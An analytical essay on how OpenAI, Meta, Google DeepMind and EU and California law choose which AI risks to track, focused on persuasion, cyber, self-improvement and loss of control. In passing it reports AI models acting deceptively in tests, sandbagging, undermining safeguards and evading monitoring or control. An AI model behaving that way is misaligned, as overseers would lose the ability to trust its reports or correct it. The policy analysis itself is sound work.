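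OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included an update on sandbagging with results from outside testers. One of them, Apollo Research, found that the model acted deceptively in roughly 4% of test runs, compared with roughly 8% for OpenAI's earlier o3. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose misbehaviour by its models. The company also released six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. These are useful, but they describe incidents and do not show how close any category is to meeting the five criteria. OpenAI seems to have published nothing comparable on nuclear weapons, although secrecy would explain part of that.

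OpenAI's supporters could say that the tier is working as intended. Staff keep studying risks that the company would otherwise have dropped, and the company promised from the start only that a category could "potentially" mature. Critics could answer that a company can use a research list to show concern without giving anything up, and that a category with no deadline can stay there indefinitely, especially if money goes to the tests that a launch depends on.

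Replication and long-range autonomy look most like risks on their way to the main list, since OpenAI names tracking as its response to replication and the July incident provided a real case of autonomous attack. If the next version keeps long-range autonomy as a research category, OpenAI should have to explain why. Nuclear weapons look more like a risk that OpenAI has set aside. OpenAI moved them because of classification and physical barriers, which its own staff can't remove through research, so an agreement with a government to test its models would do more.

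Sandbagging and undermining safeguards do not belong on a waiting list. OpenAI could keep them out of the Tracked Categories and still require staff to test every covered model for both before accepting any other result. For the remaining categories, it could publish the outcome of each review, stating which criterion the risk still fails and what would change that. If a risk failed the same criterion for the same reason several years in a row, readers would know that research alone was not going to change its status.

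## Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and others kept it

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It moved nuclear weapons to its research list, but not persuasion. No developer has excluded a risk more clearly, because OpenAI had already published thresholds for persuasion and tested models against them.

### The four levels OpenAI set in 2023

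OpenAI's beta framework rated a model's persuasiveness by comparing it with that of people. The main worry was that models would make strong persuasion cheap. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce material up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Why it mattered to OpenAI |
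|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states" |

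Under the beta's rule against releasing models rated above Medium, a High rating for persuasion could have blocked a launch.

Persuasion was also one of the first categories in which a model rose above Low. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories. To test persuasion, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Audio clips made with the model's voice shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. A week later, hardly any of the shift remained.

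The upper levels of persuasion risk were much harder to test. Researchers can pay people to hold conversations and compare the results with a chatbot's, but they can't get a similar human baseline for a country-wide change agent.

### Which test persuasion failed

OpenAI explained its decision in one sentence of version 2 of its framework, which says that the framework focuses on risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first phrase suggests that persuasion failed the severity test, but the second could refer to any of the five criteria.

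Mowshowitz found only one technical explanation in the criteria, that harms from persuasion are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. But OpenAI's treatment of its other risks suggests that persuasion failed on severity. A risk that fails the criteria can still become a Research Category if it could "cause or contribute to severe harm" and OpenAI is working on it, and OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are. So if persuasion had failed only on speed or measurability, it would be a Research Category, as nuclear weapons are. Leaving it off both the tracked and research lists is consistent only if OpenAI thought persuasion could not contribute to severe harm.

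That is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2023, since anyone who could control a nation-state could kill thousands of people. OpenAI may have decided that no model would become that persuasive. More likely, it was thinking of persuasion as it existed in 2025, because the measures it listed in place of tracking address political campaigning, influence operations and faked media. But for biology and cybersecurity, it set thresholds for abilities that its models did not yet have.

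### Persuasion against the five tests

The best evidence that persuasion can cause severe harm comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the violence. At least half a million people died, so even 1% of the deaths would pass OpenAI's threshold of thousands. But RTLM had allies in the government and militias ready to act, which most propaganda lacks. Most political manipulation would qualify as severe only if OpenAI counted harm to democracy, which its definition of severe harm leaves out.

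The Rwandan case also shows that a harm with many causes can still have a plausible pathway. But Yanagizawa-Drott could separate the radio's effect from those of other causes only because the hills created a natural comparison, and he did so long afterwards, whereas a developer has to decide before release.

The Rwandan radio station RTLM incited killings without AI, so the case that best shows persuasion can cause severe harm also suggests that the harm isn't new. The reply is that AI makes persuasion cheaper. Suppose a conversation costs $20 with a human campaigner and 5 cents with a chatbot, which is 400 times cheaper. If the campaign must also spend $5 to get each person to talk, the totals become $25 and $5.05, and the chatbot campaign is only about five times cheaper. Even the smaller saving is enough to pass OpenAI's novelty test, which sets no minimum.

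The case for tracking persuasion looks weakest on speed, because people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back. Societies can even reverse an election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after the authorities released intelligence about an online influence campaign, and the country voted again the following May. But the remedy depended on intelligence services that noticed the campaign and a court willing to act on what they found. Some harms from persuasion, such as killings that follow incitement, cannot be remedied.

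A model could also manipulate one well-placed person. If it talked an engineer into handing over a company's model weights, the harm would be complete within minutes and nobody could recall the weights. The 2023 threshold mentioned "extracting secrets", but OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion is mostly about political views. Manipulating one person easily passes the speed test, but spies and fraudsters have always done it, so its novelty again depends on how much it costs and who can do it. AI Lab Watch, which thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion, was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but less worried about models changing people's views, which it took to be OpenAI's focus.

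OpenAI could have kept the part of its persuasion category about manipulating individuals and dropped the rest. Its research category on long-range autonomy includes social engineering, but not cases where a criminal directs a model to manipulate an engineer.

### What experiments have measured

The evidence has changed most on the measurability test. Researchers can now measure quite precisely how much one conversation changes a person's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than model size or personalised messages. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

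Given these results, a company that tested only its ordinary chatbot could badly underestimate what a propagandist might get from the model with some extra training. OpenAI already tries to match a determined attacker's efforts when it tests for biological and cyber risks.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on voters in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

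By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. OpenAI's 2023 scale defined Medium by comparison with an op-ed or a randomly chosen person, so these systems appear to be well past that level. It is impossible to say whether they have reached High, because the benchmark for that level was a country-wide change agent and the preprint compared AI with debate champions and canvassers.

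The donations are better evidence than survey answers because people had to act. But people generally give money they can spare, whereas OpenAI's Critical level concerned actions against a person's own interest.

None of these experiments measured severe harm. Their participants had agreed to take part, and most voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analysed 49 field experiments on traditional campaigning in the United States. Its best estimate of the campaigning's effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

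If a chatbot talked with 5% of voters and switched the votes of 4% of them, it would switch 0.2% of all votes. That would change the margin between two candidates by 0.4 percentage points, enough to reverse a very close election but not most elections. Staff would then have to estimate how many deaths or how much financial loss the wrong winner would cause, which experiments with volunteers can't measure.

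Persuasion meets the first half of OpenAI's measurability test because people can build evaluations for it. It is much less clear that the scores "closely track" severe harm, but written biology tests have the same weakness, and OpenAI still tracks biological weapons.

### How critics and supporters reacted

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that reactions were split the day after OpenAI published version 2. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy institutes, thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who understand little about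 AI, or people living under authoritarian governments.

Radsch's objection exposes a gap in the experiments, which mostly report averages. Suppose a model could persuade one user in a thousand to do something dangerous and had no effect on anyone else. A study of 2,000 people would include about two such users, who would barely change the average, but a model with 100 million users would have 100,000 of them. Experiments on adult volunteers are also poor evidence about children.

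Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. The GPT-4o rating gives her concern some support, and later experiments give it more. But they don't establish that OpenAI dropped persuasion because its models were getting better at it, since the models were also improving at biology and hacking, and OpenAI kept both on the list.

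An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion also has good uses, and Goldman and Kahn point to research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents with little loss of usefulness, but the skills that help a model win over a voter also help it persuade a patient to take her medicine. OpenAI might therefore have found it very hard to bring a High rating under the 2023 rules back down to Medium without making the model worse at ordinary work.

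Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, took a more neutral view. He read the change as a move from treating persuasion as a core risk to leaving it to society and regulators, or to OpenAI's usage rules. He noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

### Solutions at the level of society

OpenAI argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its work with lawmakers and other companies to support bills in Florida and California on labelling AI content.

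These measures help most against faked pictures and recordings, because knowing the origin exposes the fake. They help much less against persuasive conversations. The people who talked with chatbots about the Canadian and Polish elections could be persuaded by an argument regardless of who made it, and a propagandist can copy a model's words into a message without any label.

Whether a risk requires society's help to manage is also not one of the five tests. OpenAI tracks biology even though it commits in the Preparedness Framework to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches Critical in that category. Governments, schools and election officials could prepare more easily for persuasive models if they knew how persuasive the next one was, and only the developer can find that out before release.

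OpenAI also relies on its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the new text models should help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect it.

The best evidence for OpenAI's approach comes from its investigations of misuse. In its first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI described five campaigns and found no sign that its tools had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. If misuse is visible and mostly fails, catching it after release may be good enough. But the models used in those campaigns were much less persuasive than those of 2026, and OpenAI's investigators can't see campaigns that run on another company's model.

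### Google DeepMind's threshold

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, a risk its framework had not previously tracked. It described the new version of the framework as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

Google DeepMind's new threshold applies to models with powerful manipulative abilities that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). It differs from OpenAI's old scale in several ways. OpenAI compared models with human persuaders, while Google DeepMind uses how much people change, which testers can measure directly. Both beliefs and behaviour must change, and they must do so in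 a context that staff have already identified. This keeps the tests manageable but would miss manipulation in a setting nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially".

Google DeepMind still classes manipulation as misuse in version 3.1 of its framework, so the threshold covers people who use a model to manipulate others. A model that manipulated its users for its own ends would fall under the company's separate work on misalignment.

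A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations involving human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described the method in March. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, called "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measure attitudes again, test whether behaviour has changed, and debrief everyone.

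Google DeepMind measures both efficacy, meaning how well a model manipulates people, and propensity, meaning how readily it does so. A misuse threshold depends mainly on efficacy, since a propagandist will tell the model to manipulate people. Propensity matters for ordinary users, whom a model may manipulate without being asked to. The experiments can show whether a model changes what participants do, which is most of what the threshold requires. They can't show that these changes would add up to severe harm across a country, and the company calls the threshold "exploratory".

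Google DeepMind has no published selection tests, so it could add manipulation without showing that the harm was instantaneous, irremediable or measurable in deaths. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not disagree much about how dangerous persuasion is. Nobody can yet make the full case that OpenAI's rules require for tracking it, whereas Google DeepMind's rules allow a provisional threshold while research continues.

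### Manipulation in OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI has since had to address persuasion again because European rules name harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI included it in the Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

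| Document | Status of persuasion or manipulation | Point at which safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023 | Tracked, with four levels | Before release, for any model above Medium |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 2025 | Not listed | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Listed, with an "exploratory" approach | None set |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, since 2025 | Critical Capability Level, also "exploratory" | Before external release, once a model reaches the level |

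OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but not for manipulation, because it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach. It attributes this to the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk area. Manipulation is new as a legal category, but OpenAI had published a four-level scale for persuasion more than two years earlier and had used it to rate models.

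OpenAI has a better argument for preferring to monitor models after release. An influence operation is a pattern across many accounts and messages, so testers who examine a model's answers one at a time before launch would not see it. Monitoring can also show whether people are paying attention to the operation. But OpenAI would learn how persuasive a model is only after millions of people had started using it.

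The lack of tiers also weakens OpenAI's process for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin, but it has no tiers for manipulation, so no result would automatically count as too high. Its 2023 scale could partly solve this. The High level would need a testable benchmark, such as the expert debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments, and OpenAI could label the tiers provisional, as it already does for most of its loss-of-control tiers.

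## Whether the admitted categories pass the same tests

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria. If OpenAI and Meta each apply their own criteria consistently, the risks they track should meet those criteria. Neither company has published findings on whether its categories meet each criterion, but both give reasons for their categories, which allow a rough check.

| Test | Biological and chemical weapons (both) | Cyberattack (both) | AI self-improvement (OpenAI) | Loss of control (Meta) |
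|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes: experts can name each stage of making a weapon and the help a model could give. | Passes: criminals already carry out every step, and a model could take over several. | Partly: OpenAI traces a path to weakened oversight but not to a particular harm. | Partly: Meta traces a path to a failed safeguard and assumes the rest. |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Partly: written tests are easy to run, but a high score is weak evidence of success in a laboratory. | Mostly: testers can count the flaws a model exploits, but not how well defenders will respond. | Doubtful: the thresholds compare research now with research in 2024, which nobody can rerun. | Partly: staff can test whether a model evades monitoring, but not how likely a catastrophe would then be. |
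| Severe | Passes: a contagious agent could kill millions, though a chemical one probably could not. | Passes for an attack on power or military systems, but is doubtful for more attacks of the ordinary kind. | Assumed: OpenAI expects severe consequences but does not say what they would be. | Assumed: Meta does not try to list the harms. |
| Net new | Passes: a novice could do what used to take trained scientists. | Passes on scale and cost, because the attacks themselves are old. | Passes automatically: without AI, no AI could improve itself. | Passes automatically, for the same reason. |
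| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes: nobody can recall a virus that has spread. | Passes for a single attack, but not for a rise in attacks over several years. | Unclear: OpenAI says only "potentially", and a company can stop training. | Passes by definition: Meta counts control as lost only if people cannot feasibly regain it. |

Biological weapons fit the tests best, with measurement their only weak point. Chemical weapons fit less well. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed several thousand people, but it took an air force and a government's stockpile. Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemists killed far fewer in Tokyo. A novice with chemical weapons would probably fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "thousands", so they seem to be on the list partly because they are grouped with biological weapons. Keeping them there adds little work, since much the same refusals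 and monitoring cover both.

### Cyberattack: one attack or many

OpenAI worries that a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". It also worries that such a model, if it also had long-range autonomy, could get past the company's own safeguards.

The first reason does not easily meet the severity test. NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread through companies around the world in 2017, is often called the most expensive cyberattack so far, and the White House estimated its cost at about $10 billion. It would take 20 such attacks to reach $200 billion. An ordinary cyberattack passes the speed test, but it is severe in OpenAI's sense only if staff add many attacks together. The combined attacks may then be severe enough, but they do not easily meet the speed test,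 because the harm grows gradually and companies can respond by patching their software and restoring their data.

An attack that shut down a country's power grid for weeks or took control of military systems could pass both tests. OpenAI describes such harms only at its Critical level. That is enough to track the category, because an area of capability qualifies if any one risk in it meets all the criteria. But the same reading would have helped persuasion qualify, since its Critical level in 2023 was about controlling nation-states.

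The second reason is that a danger harms people only by weakening other protections. OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards in its research tier for this reason, but in cybersecurity it treats the same reason as an argument for tracking. This matters a good deal because AI Lab Watch points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and the cyber thresholds worried AI Lab Watch most.

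Cybersecurity is the most measurable of the admitted categories. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI suspected the answers had leaked into the model's training data. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Few other risks let testers replace a compromised test with new real cases within weeks.

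But these scores measure an ability that also helps defenders. Suppose a kind of software has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, attackers find 300 of them a year, and a new model could find them all. If defenders get the model first and fix 900, attackers are left with 100, so the danger has fallen even though the model's score has risen. If attackers get it first, they have all 1,000. Meta seems to recognise this, since it promises to study how a capability affects attackers relative to defenders once a model reaches its threshold. OpenAI's criterion requires evaluations that "closely track" severe harm, and cyber evaluations do that only under some assumption about who uses the model first.

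### Self-improvement and the missing harm

When OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own, it described the risk as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Those phrases are hard to reconcile with two of its criteria, which require a causal pathway to a severe harm and evaluations that track that harm.

The framework's list of thresholds has a column for the severe harm associated with each. For a Critical biological model, OpenAI mentions millions of deaths. For a High self-improving model, it says that acceleration may be beginning and that the company will need to have made progress by then on safety research, operations and security. That is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't a harm. OpenAI goes further in the Critical entry for self-improvement, warning that new capabilities and risks could emerge too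 fast for its oversight to identify them and that people might lose control of the system itself as a result.

An example can fill in the missing steps. Suppose OpenAI needs six months to build safeguards for each new level of dangerous ability, and models reach a new level once a year. The safeguards are ready in time if work on them starts early enough. If AI makes research five times faster but safeguards still take six months, models reach a new level about every ten weeks, and by the time the safeguards for one level are ready, models are two levels further on. Somebody could then use an unprotected model to make a biological weapon. That is a causal pathway, but the biological weapon causes the deaths, and self-improvement only removes the time the company would have used to prevent them.

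On this account, self-improvement is much like sandbagging, because both harm people only by defeating a protection. OpenAI would be consistent if it tracked both or neither.

OpenAI is probably right to track self-improvement, because it would need its safeguards before the acceleration began. But its written tests do not clearly support that decision.

It is also doubtful that this category passes the last test, which covers harms that are "inevitable" for lack of a remedy. OpenAI calls this harm "potentially irremediable". A company can stop a training run, as OpenAI did in August. The harm becomes irremediable only if people can no longer stop the system, or if rivals continue anyway.

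### Measuring the speed of research

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its impact equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's figure, its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do, which sounds like three assistants per researcher.

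The net gain may be much less. If researchers throw away a third of the agents' work and spend a fifth of a day checking each agent-day, the net gain from three agent-days is 1.4 (2 − 0.6). If they throw away two thirds and spend 0.3 of a day checking each, it is 0.1 (1 − 0.9). The first result is above the level of one full-time assistant and the second is almost nothing, so the published figure is not enough to determine whether a model has reached High.

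OpenAI's two signs that a model has reached Critical are no easier to interpret. The first is a shorter time between generations of models, but more computing power or more staff could also cause that, so a faster pace does not show how much the model contributed. The second is a research agent better than any human scientist, and recognising one depends on judging its overall ability. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI thinks this is getting harder, because a model may beat people in some areas and remain difficult to evaluate in others.

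For now the gap may be wide enough that precision doesn't matter. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Precision will matter when it is harder to tell whether such self-improvement is happening.

Meta measures acceleration differently. It checks whether a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. This must happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders could check this, which is an advantage over OpenAI's threshold. But the result depends on how hard the benchmarks are, and leaked answers can produce a perfect score, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench.

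### How Meta admits loss of control

Meta's glossary defines a catastrophic outcome as one with devastating effects on humanity. Under loss of control, Meta lists two failures, one in evaluating a model before release and one in monitoring it afterwards, and neither is devastating in itself. Meta assumes that catastrophe would follow, and explains in a footnote that it considers it unrealistic that a system nobody controlled would "always perform as intended".

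Meta's assumption is reasonable only if the loss of control is permanent, or nearly so, because the chance of catastrophe grows with time. If an uncontrolled system had a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance would be about 18% over ten years and about half over 35 years, but only 2% if people regained control after one year. Meta's definition of loss of control includes this condition, so anything that meets the definition automatically passes the irremediability test.

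The same method might also admit risks that the companies leave out, such as political surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. A model that could read everyone's messages might let a government do the same work with a few thousand. The harm is new because so few staff would be needed. It would undermine citizens' ability to organise and remove their rulers, and many routes to mass killing involve the loss of that safeguard. Testers could measure how accurately a model picks out dissidents from sample messages. If a company may assume that catastrophe eventually follows, as Meta does for loss of control, surveillance has a good claim to a place on the list.

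Meta could fairly object that people do recover from dictatorship, and that East Germany's government fell in 1989. But this objection is about permanence, and Meta has not shown that a company that lost the ability to monitor its models could never regain it. The same question of permanence would apply to persuasion.

The method would exclude some risks. Most routes to a nuclear weapon require getting past the safeguards on fissile material, and Meta thinks AI does little to help anyone do that.

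### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that staff made honest judgements with vague words. "Severe", "plausible" and "feasible" are loose enough that reasonable people could put self-improvement on the list even if they can't name the harm. There is little doubt that the concern is sincere, since Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown.

Another possibility is that OpenAI wrote the tests to fit a list it had already chosen. It was tracking four categories in 2023, well before it had criteria for them, and every category it tracks now is one of those four or a part of one. OpenAI has used the tests to remove risks from the list but never to add one. This would be expected if staff first decided what to keep and then described it, but also if the 2023 list was too long and otherwise sound.

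Companies may also have copied one another. OpenAI credits Meta for its criteria and Anthropic for the format of its reports. Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish no selection tests, yet they also cover biological weapons and AI research. Imitation could explain why the lists overlap, but not why they differ on manipulation and nuclear weapons.

Business interest could also influence which risks a company tracks, in two opposite ways. A company might leave off risks that would be expensive to guard against, or it might track abilities it wants to sell, because customers and governments will ask how it keeps them safe. OpenAI's framework introduces each tracked category with its benefits, such as cures and better cyberdefence. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's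 three main goals. The High level for self-improvement requires only security controls, but the Critical level would halt work on that researcher, and the cyber category has already delayed Astra. Because business interest could explain either tracking a risk or ignoring it, it explains very little unless someone says in advance which to expect.

### Evidence that would separate them

Dated drafts and the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would show whether staff applied the tests before or after they settled the list of categories. A change in a test's wording just after a risk they favoured had failed it would be strong evidence that they fitted the tests to the list.

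A researcher with no inside access could give several independent panels the five tests and short descriptions of 20 risks, without saying which ones the companies track. If the panels disagreed with each other, the tests would be too vague to decide much. If they agreed with each other and with OpenAI, its judgements would look principled. If they agreed with each other but not with OpenAI, something other than the tests must have shaped its list. Mowshowitz tried a very small version when he put OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion to its o3 model, which described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". One answer from one model proves little, but the method takes little effort.

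If one company adds a risk to its framework and the others follow within months, without any new evidence of danger, they are probably copying.

The effect of business interests should be clearest when a category starts to cost money. Cybersecurity was the first case, and OpenAI applied the Critical threshold as written in 2025 and accepted the delay. Self-improvement will be a harder case because the threshold restricts something the company is trying to build. OpenAI is rewriting its framework now. If it loosens that threshold shortly before a model would reach it, without giving new evidence about the danger, commercial interest will be the most likely reason.

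## What European and American law lists instead

OpenAI can change its own criteria if its leadership agrees, but not the lists of risks that lawmakers write. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has done so since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws uses the tests that OpenAI and Meta published.

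### The European definition

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, a systemic risk meets three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
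- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from the model to the products that other companies build with it.

This covers much more than deaths and financial losses. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the same Act, gives examples that include damage to democratic processes, discriminatory content, loss of privacy and models that copy themselves. A harm to voters can therefore be a systemic risk even if OpenAI could not count it in deaths or dollars.

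### How the Code selects risks

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) explains how a company should find these risks, which the definition does not. Independent experts drafted the chapter. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

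A company that signs the Code must assess four named risks and search for others. Staff first list risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They take into account research, similar models, serious incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The examples they must draw on include public mental health, the environment, concentration of power, and intimate images made without consent. Staff then analyse each risk's characteristics and decide which risks are systemic.

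Some of these characteristics are essential, and they are the three conditions in the Act's definition. Six others only contribute:

- The risk grows with the model's abilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- People would find the harm difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

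In Europe, speed and irreversibility therefore count toward listing a risk but are not required, whereas OpenAI and Meta exclude any risk that has neither. Suppose doctors who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Under the Code, a company would consider whether this harm was specific to the most advanced models, whether it would significantly affect public health, and whether it could spread through medical software built on the model. If so, the company could list the harm even though it is slow. But the Code sets no weights for the contributing characteristics, so two companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

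The first essential characteristic resembles the developers' novelty test but uses a different comparison. OpenAI and Meta compare a world with AI to a world without it, while staff applying the Code compare the most advanced models with weaker ones. Older image generators can already produce intimate images without consent, so a company could decide that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, even though the Code lists it as an example.

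This baseline moves as models improve. If most mid-sized models could help with a certain kind of fraud by 2028, the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier, even though more people could then commit it. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

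Measurability matters only after the risks are chosen, when the company sets "risk tiers", levels of ability that help it decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company may use other criteria for a risk its staff identified if tiers do not suit it, but it must use tiers for the four named risks. So a signatory that cannot measure a named risk has to develop a way to measure it, whereas OpenAI can leave an unmeasurable risk off its tracked list.

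The companies' other requirements also come later under the Code. Signatories write scenarios after identifying a risk, not as a condition for listing it. They then estimate its probability and severity, though a rating such as "unlikely" is enough. Their tests must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

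### The four named risks

The drafters settled four risks in advance, partly on the basis of international practice:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons significantly easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or improves itself.
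- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

A signatory cannot drop any of these risks by arguing that the risk fails a test. The definitions also include several risks that OpenAI treats as research topics or does not list, such as nuclear weapons, self-replication and the manipulation of one well-placed person.

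### California's closed list

California's legislators chose a much narrower definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing at least one of three things:

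- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harms outside the list don't count, however many people they affect. The list omits political persuasion and covers self-improvement only if it leads to one of the listed incidents. It also leaves out many cyberattacks that people direct. If a gang used a model to attack a hospital network and 60 patients died, the attack would qualify under the cyberattack entry only if the gang had exercised no meaningful oversight. The definition does not explain "meaningful", so the attack might still qualify if the gang chose the hospital and left the rest to the model. OpenAI's cyber category can cover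 such attacks whether or not people oversee them.

Much like a speed test, the single-incident rule excludes harms made up of many small events over several years, because no single event reaches the required size.

Legislators changed these boundaries during drafting. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. A later California Legislature analysis lists amendments that narrowed several definitions and added exemptions.

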